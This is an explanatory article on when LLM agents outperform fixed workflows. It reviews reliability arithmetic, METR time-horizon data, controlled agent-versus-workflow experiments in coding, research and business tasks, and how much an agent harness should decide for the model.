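Catching nine errors in ten lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) warns against expecting this to be easy. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means making a tenth as many errors, and in Gorman's experience of safety-critical software, it is as hard as getting to 90% was. METR is more hopeful, as the task lengths that agents handle with 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates. It expects similar growth at higher reliability, though it has too few suitable tasks to measure 99%.

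The calculation assumes that every step has to be right, that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that repairing an error takes no extra work and leaves no damage. Some of these assumptions make it too pessimistic, since an agent that reads an irrelevant file loses a little time but can still succeed. Others make it too optimistic, because an agent that misreads an error message at step 3 may spend the next ten steps on the wrong problem.

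METR's results for GPT-5 clearly don't fit the assumption that errors are equally likely and independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. In fact GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Many failures therefore seem to come from something in the task that the agent can't do, and running the agent again won't help much.

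An agent catches more errors when it can easily check its work. Software is easy to check because a failing test often shows where the mistake is. The research group Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. In Epoch AI's benchmark for long coding projects, AI rebuilds entire programs. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can do this from start to finish without the original source code.

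Even in software, an agent that checks only whether its tests pass will miss declines in code quality. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had coding agents extend their own work over many rounds and found that quality problems built up. Besides testing whether the code worked, it measured how wordy the code became and how much its structure decayed.

Whether an agent beats a workflow depends on how many errors the agent leaves uncorrected and how many cases the workflow doesn't cover. Suppose a workflow covers 60% of the causes of test failures and finds the cause in 95% of those cases, so it succeeds on 57% of all failures. An agent that needs 20 steps does better than this if it corrects nine in ten of its errors, and worse if it corrects none. If the team extends the workflow to cover 98% of causes, the workflow succeeds 93% of the time and beats even the better agent.

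### How long a task agents can finish

Much of the evidence that models choose well enough comes from METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

```
chance of success on a task that takes a person time t = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)
```

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The number b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

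In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of passing 40. The estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had recently expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

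METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates.

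The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours.

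METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, including one in which models designed tests of AI for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard and models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the argument because an agent often has to judge whether an approach is promising without a test to check it against.

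OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures for real work, from tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. These are the estimated shares that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates roughly doubled or more in seven months, though OpenAI says some of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Engineers can test that code too, so ease of checking can't fully explain the results.

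These figures fit the simple compounding calculation poorly. If errors were independent and a task twice as long took twice as many steps, its success rate would be the square of the shorter task's. That predicts 21% for the longer tasks in October and 5% in March, well below the actual 35% and 13%. As with GPT-5, the most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Researchers may also hand over only the long tasks that look easy.

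People still caught some of the errors. In OpenAI's data for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report also criticized the agents' research judgment.

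These results differ greatly from METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a company's own tasks often depend on past conversations and knowledge of its code. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, who also lacks that context.

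Both sets of figures come mainly from computing, as does most other evidence on agents. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto American jobs and found that the benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. They classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, yet these fields make up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. There is good evidence that models choose steps well enough in software tasks with clear tests, but much less evidence either way for most other office work.

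### Tools, feedback and extra computation

METR gives each model a harness that suits it, such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, and measures the resulting agent. It doesn't test a fixed workflow on the same tasks. A longer time horizon shows that agents have improved, but agents also have tools, see the results of their actions and use far more computation than a single reply does. Any of these could explain what they achieve, even if letting the model choose the steps added nothing.

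EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says the rise may reflect more activity, more expensive models and changes to the agents' behaviour and harnesses. Several things that could raise success rates were therefore changing at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

An experiment could separate them by giving one model the same tasks and token budget in six different set-ups:

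| Set-up | Tools | Sees results during the run | What decides the order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long single call | No | No | No outside steps |
| Blind plan | Yes | No | The model, before it starts |
| Fixed workflow | Yes | Yes | Code, in a set order |
| Adaptive workflow | Yes | Yes | Code, using a rule that depends on results |
| Borrowed steps | Yes | Yes | A recording of an agent on another task |
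| Agent | Yes | Yes | The model, one step at a time |

The long single call tests whether extra computation is enough, since the model can use its whole budget for reasoning. The adaptive workflow is the most important comparison for the argument, because if it does as well as the agent, the benefit comes from adapting to results, regardless of whether code or the model does the adapting.

Psychologists call the set-up with borrowed steps a yoked control. Suppose an agent working on another bug ran a test, read two files, searched and then edited. The model must use the same tools in the same order on its own bug, though it can choose which files to read. It makes as many tool calls as that agent and gets real results, but the order no longer depends on what it finds. If it does as well as an agent that chooses its own steps, choosing the order wasn't what helped.

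This would work only if the tools were narrow. If one tool can run any command, a model can choose almost anything through that tool's input, whatever the recording specifies. The people who write the workflows would also need as much time to improve them as the people who build the agent's harness are given.

The tasks should include some with known steps and some that are open-ended. If the argument is right, the agent's lead should be large on the open-ended tasks and close to zero on the others. An equally large lead on both would suggest that agents do better for some other reason, such as better prompts. Researchers have run parts of this comparison. No architecture was consistently best in the SWE-bench rankings, which is a reason not to assume the result of the full comparison.

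However, the effects of feedback and control can't be completely separated. An agent that never sees a result could do just as well by writing its whole plan at the start, so control over later steps adds nothing without feedback. The experiment can measure how much control adds when the agent sees results, but it can't attribute a fixed share of the improvement to control.

### The same model in a different system

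Another objection is that the model is the same function in both uses, so rearranging the software around it seems unlikely to make it more capable.

The reply is that the extra capability belongs to the whole system. If f is the model, h the history and E whatever carries out a step and returns the result, then

```
single call:  reply = f(task)
agent loop:   next h = h + f(h) + E(f(h))
```

The loop's output depends on f and E together, and on the harness's stopping rules. Likewise, in the search through 1,024 changes, running the test is the same operation whether someone picks the versions in advance or one at a time, but using each result to pick the next version cuts the number of runs from 1,023 to 10.

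In "Recursive Language Models," Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 failed almost completely at a pairwise comparison task on its own but did far better, without retraining, once it could examine the prompt with code. The improvement came from the system around the model. The comparison doesn't show how much of it came from letting the model choose the steps, because the model also gained new tools.

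The objection is right that a loop can't get more out of a model than the model can produce. If no history an agent could reach would lead its model to output the step the agent needs, running the agent for longer won't help. That may be what happened on the tasks GPT-5 failed every time.

A model in a loop also gets different inputs. In a workflow, people write most of the text around each call and can test it on past cases. After 30 steps in a loop, most of the prompt is tool results and the model's own earlier output, including any undetected mistakes. A model can be excellent at answering single questions and still handle such histories badly. Companies now train models to handle them by using complete runs with tools, which changes the models' parameters. So when a newer model in a loop beats an older one in a workflow, the two systems differ in their parameters as well as in how the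 steps are chosen.

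## Experiments comparing agents with fixed workflows

A fair comparison uses the same model for the agent and the workflow, because a newer model can beat an older one whatever system it runs in. The two should also have the same tools, the same amount of tuning by people, the same budget per task and the same number of attempts. Few published comparisons match all five conditions, and the conditions they miss vary.

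### Counting attempts and money

Researchers can easily overlook how many attempts each system gets. Suppose a model writes a correct program 40% of the time, and a test shows whether the program works. If attempts are independent, a system that tries up to five times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A researcher who compared it with a system that gets one attempt might wrongly attribute the difference to planning or self-criticism.

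Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed that research on coding agents had this problem. They reran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler programs. After a failed test, the agents debugged the code, explored other solutions or wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. One of the simpler programs just called the model again, up to five times, until its code passed the example tests. Another, called warming, did the same but made the output a little more random each time. A third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after failures.

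The best agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its own agent with programs like warming, so nobody had good evidence that reflection or debugging caused the high scores. They accepted that these methods might help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

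"AI Agents That Matter" recommends reporting accuracy and cost together. It also recommends hiding some tasks from developers until the final test, because they can otherwise build in shortcuts, even unintentionally, that work only on the tasks they have seen.

Some later tests follow this advice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) presents shared software that runs many kinds of agent on many benchmarks and records the cost of each run. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, runs every model in the same minimal ReAct-style loop and counts both tokens and computing time in the total cost. But *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, still lists standard tools, cost reporting and stability across runs as open problems, and recommends that researchers disclose retries and human help.

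A thin loop is a fair way to compare models, because a heavily engineered harness would favour the models its developers tuned it for. It is less fair for comparing agents with workflows, because the loop is at a disadvantage against a workflow that someone has spent weeks improving.

### Nineteen tasks with one model

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. Over about six weeks, they built systems for 19 tasks in finance, medicine, planning, mathematics and other areas, then tuned them on practice examples and tested them on new ones. Every system used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that newer models have since surpassed.

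Each task had a workflow, an ordinary Python function that called tools in a set order. Some of these tools were "pseudo-tools", which the program called like any other tool but which called the language model with only the information it needed for one subtask. A ReAct loop had the same tools and pseudo-tools, but the model chose the order in which to call them. The experiments also included a single prompt with the same instructions and no tools, a single prompt that a person had tuned, and a version in which the model wrote a complete program of tool calls before any tool ran.

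| Set-up | Average accuracy | Cost per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| ReAct loop | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Single prompt, tuned by a person | 0.56 | $0.46 |
| Whole plan written first, as code | 0.49 | $0.90 |
| Single prompt, default wording | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The workflow did best on average, but the results for individual tasks vary a lot:

| Task | Workflow | ReAct loop | Default prompt | Cost of workflow | Cost of loop |
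|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA: calculations from financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| RuleArena Tax: working out US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| MedAgentBench: jobs in a medical records system | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Date Understanding: finding a date from a description | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Penguins: looking up facts in a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
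| τ-bench Retail: customer service conversations | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | $4.75 | $7.03 |

The loop won on 7 of the 19 tasks, by between 1 and 9 points. The workflow won on the other 12, in some cases by far more. Without FinQA and the tax task, the workflow's lead in the averages shrinks from 8 points to 4. Some of the loop's wins are too small to mean much. Its lead on the retail test, for example, amounts to two of 54 conversations.

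Tuned single prompts matched the loop's average at less than a third of its cost, and they beat the hand-built workflow on 9 of the 19 tasks. On the penguin questions, even the default prompt beat both more elaborate systems, presumably because the model could answer directly and each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. But the model can't look up a patient's record with only a single prompt, so every single-prompt version scored zero on MedAgentBench.

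These results are good evidence that a developer who knows a task well can often beat a basic agent loop by writing out the steps. They are weaker evidence about whether the developer or the model should choose the steps, because the workflow contained knowledge that the loop didn't have. Both used the same model and tools, but Kumar and colleagues had worked out a good procedure for each task and written it into the workflow, while the loop got a prompt that the software generated from the task's description. They withheld that knowledge from the loop on purpose, to measure how much it helped.

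The tuned prompts suggest that such knowledge helps whether or not it is in code. Much of their improvement came from instructions that recommended a procedure. Without those instructions, the average fell from 0.56 to 0.50. A loop with the same instructions might also have done better, but the published results don't include that comparison.

The tools may also have limited the loop's performance, since people had designed them with workflows in mind. In a second experiment, which covered eight of the tasks and ran the loop on a slightly older DeepSeek model, a program read the records of earlier runs and turned the most common reasoning steps into new pseudo-tools. With these, the loop's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost matching the hand-built workflow's 0.55. But the average cost rose to $11.17 per 100 examples, largely because of one expensive task about basketball contracts.

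Kumar and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write and revise fixed workflows for the same tasks. These workflows averaged between 0.62 and 0.76, better than the hand-built ones. On some tasks, the model wrote ordinary Python that solved the problem without calling a language model. It found no such shortcut on three sets of logic puzzles, where the best of the rewritten workflows averaged 0.73. The loop with the new tools averaged 0.71 on these puzzles and cost about nine times as much. The workflows' scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever round of revision did best. Still, on these puzzles a fixed workflow could achieve most of the loop's gain from better tools at a much lower cost.

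Most of the 19 tasks aren't open-ended either. The steps for calculating income tax or finding a free slot in several calendars don't depend on surprises. The retail task is the main exception, since nobody knows in advance what a customer will say. In one version, the model had to write its whole plan first, much like the "blind plan" in the experiment proposed earlier, though its code could still branch on a tool's result. This version scored 0.15 on the retail task, against 0.56 for the loop. On the tax task, it scored 0.43, against 0.15 for the loop. Reacting to each result helped a lot when the results were unpredictable, but seems to have lowered the score when they weren't.

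Finally, a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The loop's tool calls often failed because the model got the format or the content wrong, and companies now train models specifically to make fewer such errors. But a better model would also improve the steps inside a workflow, so the result of repeating the experiment with one isn't obvious.

### What the loop's freedom costs

The loop cost more than the workflow on all 19 tasks, and 2.4 times as much on average. The two cost nearly the same on MedAgentBench, but the loop cost about ten times as much on arithmetic problems with tables.

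Agents use more tokens than fixed workflows partly because each call in a loop resends the growing history. With an opening prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per round, six calls in a loop send 27,000 tokens, while six separate calls of 2,000 tokens send 12,000. An agent also uses tokens to choose each step and to repeat calls that failed. Caching reduces only the cost of resending the history.

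Whether the extra cost matters depends on what a failure costs. If a system costs c per task and succeeds with probability s, and a person has to spend F putting each failure right, then

```
expected cost per task = c + (1 − s)F
```

In the retail test, the loop cost 2.28 cents more per conversation and succeeded 4 percentage points more often. If that difference is real, the loop saves money when a failure costs more than 57 cents. On the date questions, the threshold is 8 cents. A few minutes of an employee's time costs more than either amount, so for many businesses accuracy matters much more than the cost of tokens.

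On the tasks where the workflow was also more accurate, the loop's only advantage is that it takes less work to set up. Suppose the workflow takes an extra $2,000 of engineers' time and each failure costs $5. At the average accuracies and costs in this experiment, the workflow saves about 41 cents per task, so it pays off after roughly 4,900 tasks. For a job that comes up only a few hundred times, the loop is cheaper overall, even though it is less accurate and costs more to run.

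### Agentless and the agents that followed it

Software repair has a longer history of such comparisons. In 2024 several groups were building agents to fix bugs, and Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, asked whether the job needed an agent. Their system, Agentless, is the fixed workflow mentioned earlier. It has three phases:

1. To find the fault, the program shows the model the bug report and a list of the project's files, and the model names the most suspicious ones. A text-similarity search adds more. The model then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit.
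2. To repair it, the model writes several candidate patches as short edits.
3. To check the patches, the model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs one of these and the project's existing tests on the patches, ranks them and submits the best.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70. This was the best result of any open-source system at the time, and OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models.

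Xia and colleagues gave three reasons why agents did worse. Agents often used their tools incorrectly. They could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, which made it hard to find the turn where things had gone wrong. They were also bad at ignoring misleading information, so one mistake could affect everything that followed.

Agents with stronger models have since caught up. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SGAGENT*, collected later results on the same 300 bugs and added a system of their own:

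| System | Who chooses the steps | Model | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless 1.5 | Code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | $1.30 |
| OpenHands | Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7% | $1.30 |
| KGCompass | Code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | $0.20 |
| SGAgent | Model, within three fixed stages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3% | $1.48 |
| KGCompass | Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 58.3% | $0.20 |
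| SWE-agent | Model | Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.7% | about $1.60 |
| SGAgent | Model, within three fixed stages | Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.7% | – |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands fixed only two more bugs than Agentless, at the same cost. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the workflow KGCompass fixed five more than SWE-agent at about an eighth of the cost. Agents were no longer clearly worse than workflows, as they had been in 2024, but they were not clearly better either. This agrees with the wider SWE-bench rankings, in which no architecture consistently came first. The newer model raised KGCompass's score by 12 points and SGAgent's by 9, so it helped the workflow at least as much.

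The systems in this comparison differ in their tools and in how many attempts they make. KGCompass and SGAgent build a map of how the parts of a project's code relate, which the other systems in the table lack. SGAgent also writes ten patches for each place it might edit, then picks one by voting and running tests. Without that selection, it fixed 37.7% of the bugs instead of 51.3%. That difference of nearly 14 points is larger than any gap in the table between systems with the same model.

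SGAgent also shows that fixed stages can help agents. One agent finds the fault, another studies the surrounding code and suggests a repair, and a third writes the patch. Each agent chooses its own searches but can't skip a stage. When Zhang and colleagues removed the middle stage, the success rate fell to 38.0%.

All of these models are now old, and the bugs in SWE-bench Lite are small compared with the week-long tasks that METR has recently reported agents finishing. Agentless would be hard to extend to tasks of that size because it selects the places to edit at the start and never revises them.

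### Searching and reading papers

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, come closer to testing the choice of steps alone. They gave PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, 248 multiple-choice questions about details deep inside biology papers. Its agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, could search for papers, gather evidence from them, follow their citations and write an answer, in any order and any number of times. It answered 66% of the questions correctly.

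They then replaced the agent's choices with a fixed sequence of searching once, gathering evidence and answering. Accuracy fell significantly (p = 0.015). They attribute the drop to the loss of the agent's ability to change its keywords and search again when it found too few relevant papers.

This result is some of the better evidence for letting a model choose the steps, but the fixed version also lacked the tool for following citations. Removing only that tool from the agent reduced the share of questions for which it found the right paper, and probably reduced its accuracy (p = 0.069). Some of the fixed version's drop may therefore come from the missing tool.

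The agent also made little use of its freedom, averaging 1.26 searches per question in its most accurate runs. If it searched at least once for every question, it searched again for at most about a quarter of them. Its instructions told it to answer once it had five pieces of evidence or had tried a few times, which is most of a rule for when to stop searching. A programmer could write that rule in code and call the model only to suggest new keywords. Such an adaptive workflow might recover much of the loss, but Skarlinski and colleagues compared the agent only with the rigid version.

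Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, ran a similar comparison on the simpler task of listing the datasets that machine-learning papers use. They tested a workflow and two agents on the same 50 papers, using the same small model (7 billion parameters). The workflow produced 158 records. An agent that checked its results against simple rules produced 165, and one that also had the model review its results produced 168.

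The agents' small lead may not be real. Each system ran only once, and nobody had a full list of the correct answers, so some of the extra records could be wrong. The second agent found 30 records that the workflow missed, but it also missed 20 that the workflow found. The agents also wrote far longer logs for a gain of at most ten records. In one case, an agent found no datasets in a theoretical paper on decision processes, which may well not have used any, and tried twice more before giving up.

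More importantly, both agents followed a fixed plan: read the file, extract the paper's details, then extract the names of its datasets. They could retry a step that scored badly, but they couldn't choose a different step. By the definitions used here, they are closer to workflows with retries, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of retries. The design also includes an agent that picks its next tool from a set of twelve, but the published results don't include it.

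### What companies build

Some companies have moved decisions from code to a language model because the code became too hard to maintain. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a system that proposes and tests improvements to models that make online recommendations. In an early version, engineers fixed the order in which a language model read papers, checked its proposals and repaired them. New kinds of paper or new starting models often needed another branch in the code. The engineers eventually let the language model decide what to read and what to repair, while the software kept control of permissions, budgets and final checks. A separate reviewing agent still has to approve each proposal.

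The change brought new problems. The agent could keep reading without settling on an idea, fill its context with material it didn't need, or reopen the whole investigation after a small criticism. The engineers added some structure back, so the agent now has to submit a complete proposal and then deal with whatever is blocking its approval.

In about 25 days of use, 560 of the system's 636 completed experiments produced a model that ranked items better than the company's existing one. Yang and colleagues don't give comparable figures for the old version, so it is unclear whether the move to an agent improved the results. Their reasons for the move fit the argument that agents help when nobody can list the cases in advance. They also replayed past research to test ways of choosing which type of experiment to run next. Complicated methods, including letting an agent decide, had no consistent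 advantage over taking the types in turn.

When the steps of a task are known in advance, companies have good reason to use a fixed workflow. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, compares a workflow built to turn diagrams of business processes into working software with two general coding agents, Roo and Cline. All three used the same language model. The workflow's software scored 9 to 20 points higher on exact use of the tools in the diagram, and its token costs were over 95% lower.

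The test suited the workflow well. Borman and colleagues drew the ten diagrams themselves, and in each one the inputs determined the right path. The software their workflow produces is a set of ReAct agents. A fixed program could have run every process in the test, but they chose agents because real customers correct themselves and change their minds.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the widest study of current practice. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 developers, 86 of whom had a system in regular or trial use, all conducted between April and November 2025. The study counted both workflows and loops as agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

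Developers said reliability was their biggest problem, and Pan and colleagues conclude that these developers deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Cost seems to have been a smaller concern. The teams interviewed said that even the best models cost very little to run compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time the models saved.

These findings show what developers trusted in 2025, not necessarily what works best. Teams with good contacts among the researchers were more likely to take part, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and OpenRouter's figures suggest that agents' share of use grew rapidly in 2026. A developer who chose a fixed workflow in 2025 because a model was unreliable may have less reason to keep it now.

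### Which tasks favour which system

In these experiments, the workflow's biggest wins came on tasks whose steps people already knew but the model didn't reliably follow, such as financial calculations and tax. Customs classification may be another example. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, assign products to customs codes in six fixed stages. They argue that the model doesn't need to plan because the tariff is already divided into chapters, headings and subheadings. They didn't test an agent on the same products, but they traced their workflow's errors. Its first choice of heading was wrong for 158 of 632 products. In 35 of those cases, its search never found the right heading, so an agent that searched again might have done better. In another 102, the right heading was still on the list in a late stage, but the model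 chose a different one. Freedom to change the order of steps would probably help less in those cases, because the model misjudged which heading fit the product.

When the whole problem fits in a short prompt and needs no outside information, a single call may beat both agents and fixed workflows, as it did on the penguin questions. This could also explain why the loop beat the workflow on several short puzzles, which the argument for agents gives no reason to expect. On two of the puzzles, a single prompt beat both, so the workflows probably split up a task that was better left whole.

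An agent is most likely to outperform a fixed workflow when information that arrives during the run, such as a customer's reply or poor search results, changes what to do next. Before choosing an agent, though, a developer should check whether a simple rule would cover most cases, such as searching again when fewer than five relevant papers turn up. The case for an agent is stronger when engineers have to keep adding branches to handle new kinds of input, as happened with the recommendation research.

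The choice between an agent and a fixed workflow also depends on how often the task comes up. Processing a million insurance forms can justify spending weeks writing a workflow, but a job that someone needs done once does not. Most of what people ask a general coding agent to do is closer to a one-time job.

None of the direct comparisons in this section includes a task that would take a person several days, although the argument for agents is strongest for long tasks. Long tasks are also the hardest to write a workflow for, so the lack of a good workflow may itself be a reason to use an agent.

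## How much the surrounding software should decide for the model

A developer who has chosen an agent over a workflow still has to settle how much to decide in the harness before the model starts work. Claude Code and a bare loop with one tool are both agents, but they leave the model different amounts to decide. Developers can build a harness that tells the model to plan before it edits anything, gives it 20 specialized tools, stops every command after a set time and shortens the history at a set length, but they make these decisions without knowing the task.

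Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that decisions made by the surrounding software, or harness, help weaker models but now hold back the best ones. Other researchers have mostly found that changing the harness has little effect on an agent's success rate, though a few have found very large effects.

### Freehand

Freehand is a general-purpose harness from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities. Its prompt is about 200 words long and prescribes no workflow. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* that a Freehand session starts with about 350 tokens of fixed text, compared with 8,500 in Claude Code and 15,100 in Codex.

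Those two harnesses also come with more than 20 tools each, while Freehand has one, which runs commands in a shell (the program behind a command line). A model that knows the usual commands loses little by having only this tool, since it can use the shell to search and edit files, run tests and write its own programs.

The model also sets a timeout for each command, and the software stops any command that runs longer. No fixed timeout suits every command, because a short one stops a slow build before it finishes and a long one wastes minutes on a command that has frozen. Having just written the command, the model can often predict whether it is more likely to be slow or to freeze.

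In Freehand, as in JAZ, the model has access to its own history. It can keep what it still needs and drop the rest, whereas compaction at a set length happens regardless of what the agent is doing. According to VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026), automatic compaction is off by default in Freehand.

After every turn, the surrounding software shows the model the size of the context, the tokens used, the cost and the time elapsed. The model can use these figures to decide when to trim its history or give up on an expensive approach.

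Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with each model maker's own harness: Codex for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Code for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini CLI for Gemini 4 Carbon. The five benchmarks included command-line work, business processes and desktop computer use. Not every model ran on every benchmark, which left 11 combinations of model and benchmark. They report that Freehand scored higher in all 11, by 5.1 percentage points on average, at 49% lower cost. In a separate timed comparison, the other harnesses took 17–62% longer.

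The gap was widest on the desktop benchmark, OSWorld 2.1. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand, at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% in Codex, at $14.94.

If the harnesses were equally good and the 11 settings independent, Freehand would win in all of them only about once in 2,000 tries. The settings share models and benchmarks, so they aren't independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. It is less clear which part of the design helped. Having fewer tools can't be the whole explanation, because Freehand also beat a shell-only harness with a fixed workflow and fixed timeouts.

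Less capable models scored 5–7 points higher with their makers' own harnesses, according to *FreeHand Agent Harness* (alokrm, 2026), a summary of the project's documentation.

Zeng and colleagues were testing their own design, so outside tests are valuable. Alfred and Bob (2026) ran a very small one in *The harness that decides least wins*. They gave eight tasks, twice each, to Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 in two harnesses built for the test. One harness required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and stopped any command still running after 20 seconds. The other followed Freehand's design.

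Both harnesses succeeded every time on seven of the eight tasks, and the freer one cost 13–17% less. The eighth task was a software build that takes 35 seconds. In the stricter harness, the models completed it once in four attempts and spent eight to ten turns dealing with the time limit. In the freer harness, both models set a longer timeout and finished in three turns every time. The whole difference in success therefore came from a time limit that was too short, which a developer could raise. Haiku also did better with more freedom, so the results didn't show weaker models benefiting from more structure, but these tasks may have been too easy for extra structure to help any model.

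### Changing the harness and running it again

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han of Shandong University asked whether switching harnesses changes an agent's results any more than rerunning the same agent does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal loop with only a shell). All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others.

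Rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. The table shows how many hard tasks each of five models solved, with commas separating repeated runs. The last column divides the cost per task in the most expensive harness by the cost in the cheapest.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Cost ratio |
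|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 1.1 |

No harness performed best across all the models. On the larger set of tasks, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of only 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though these two harnesses send the most and the least text with each step.

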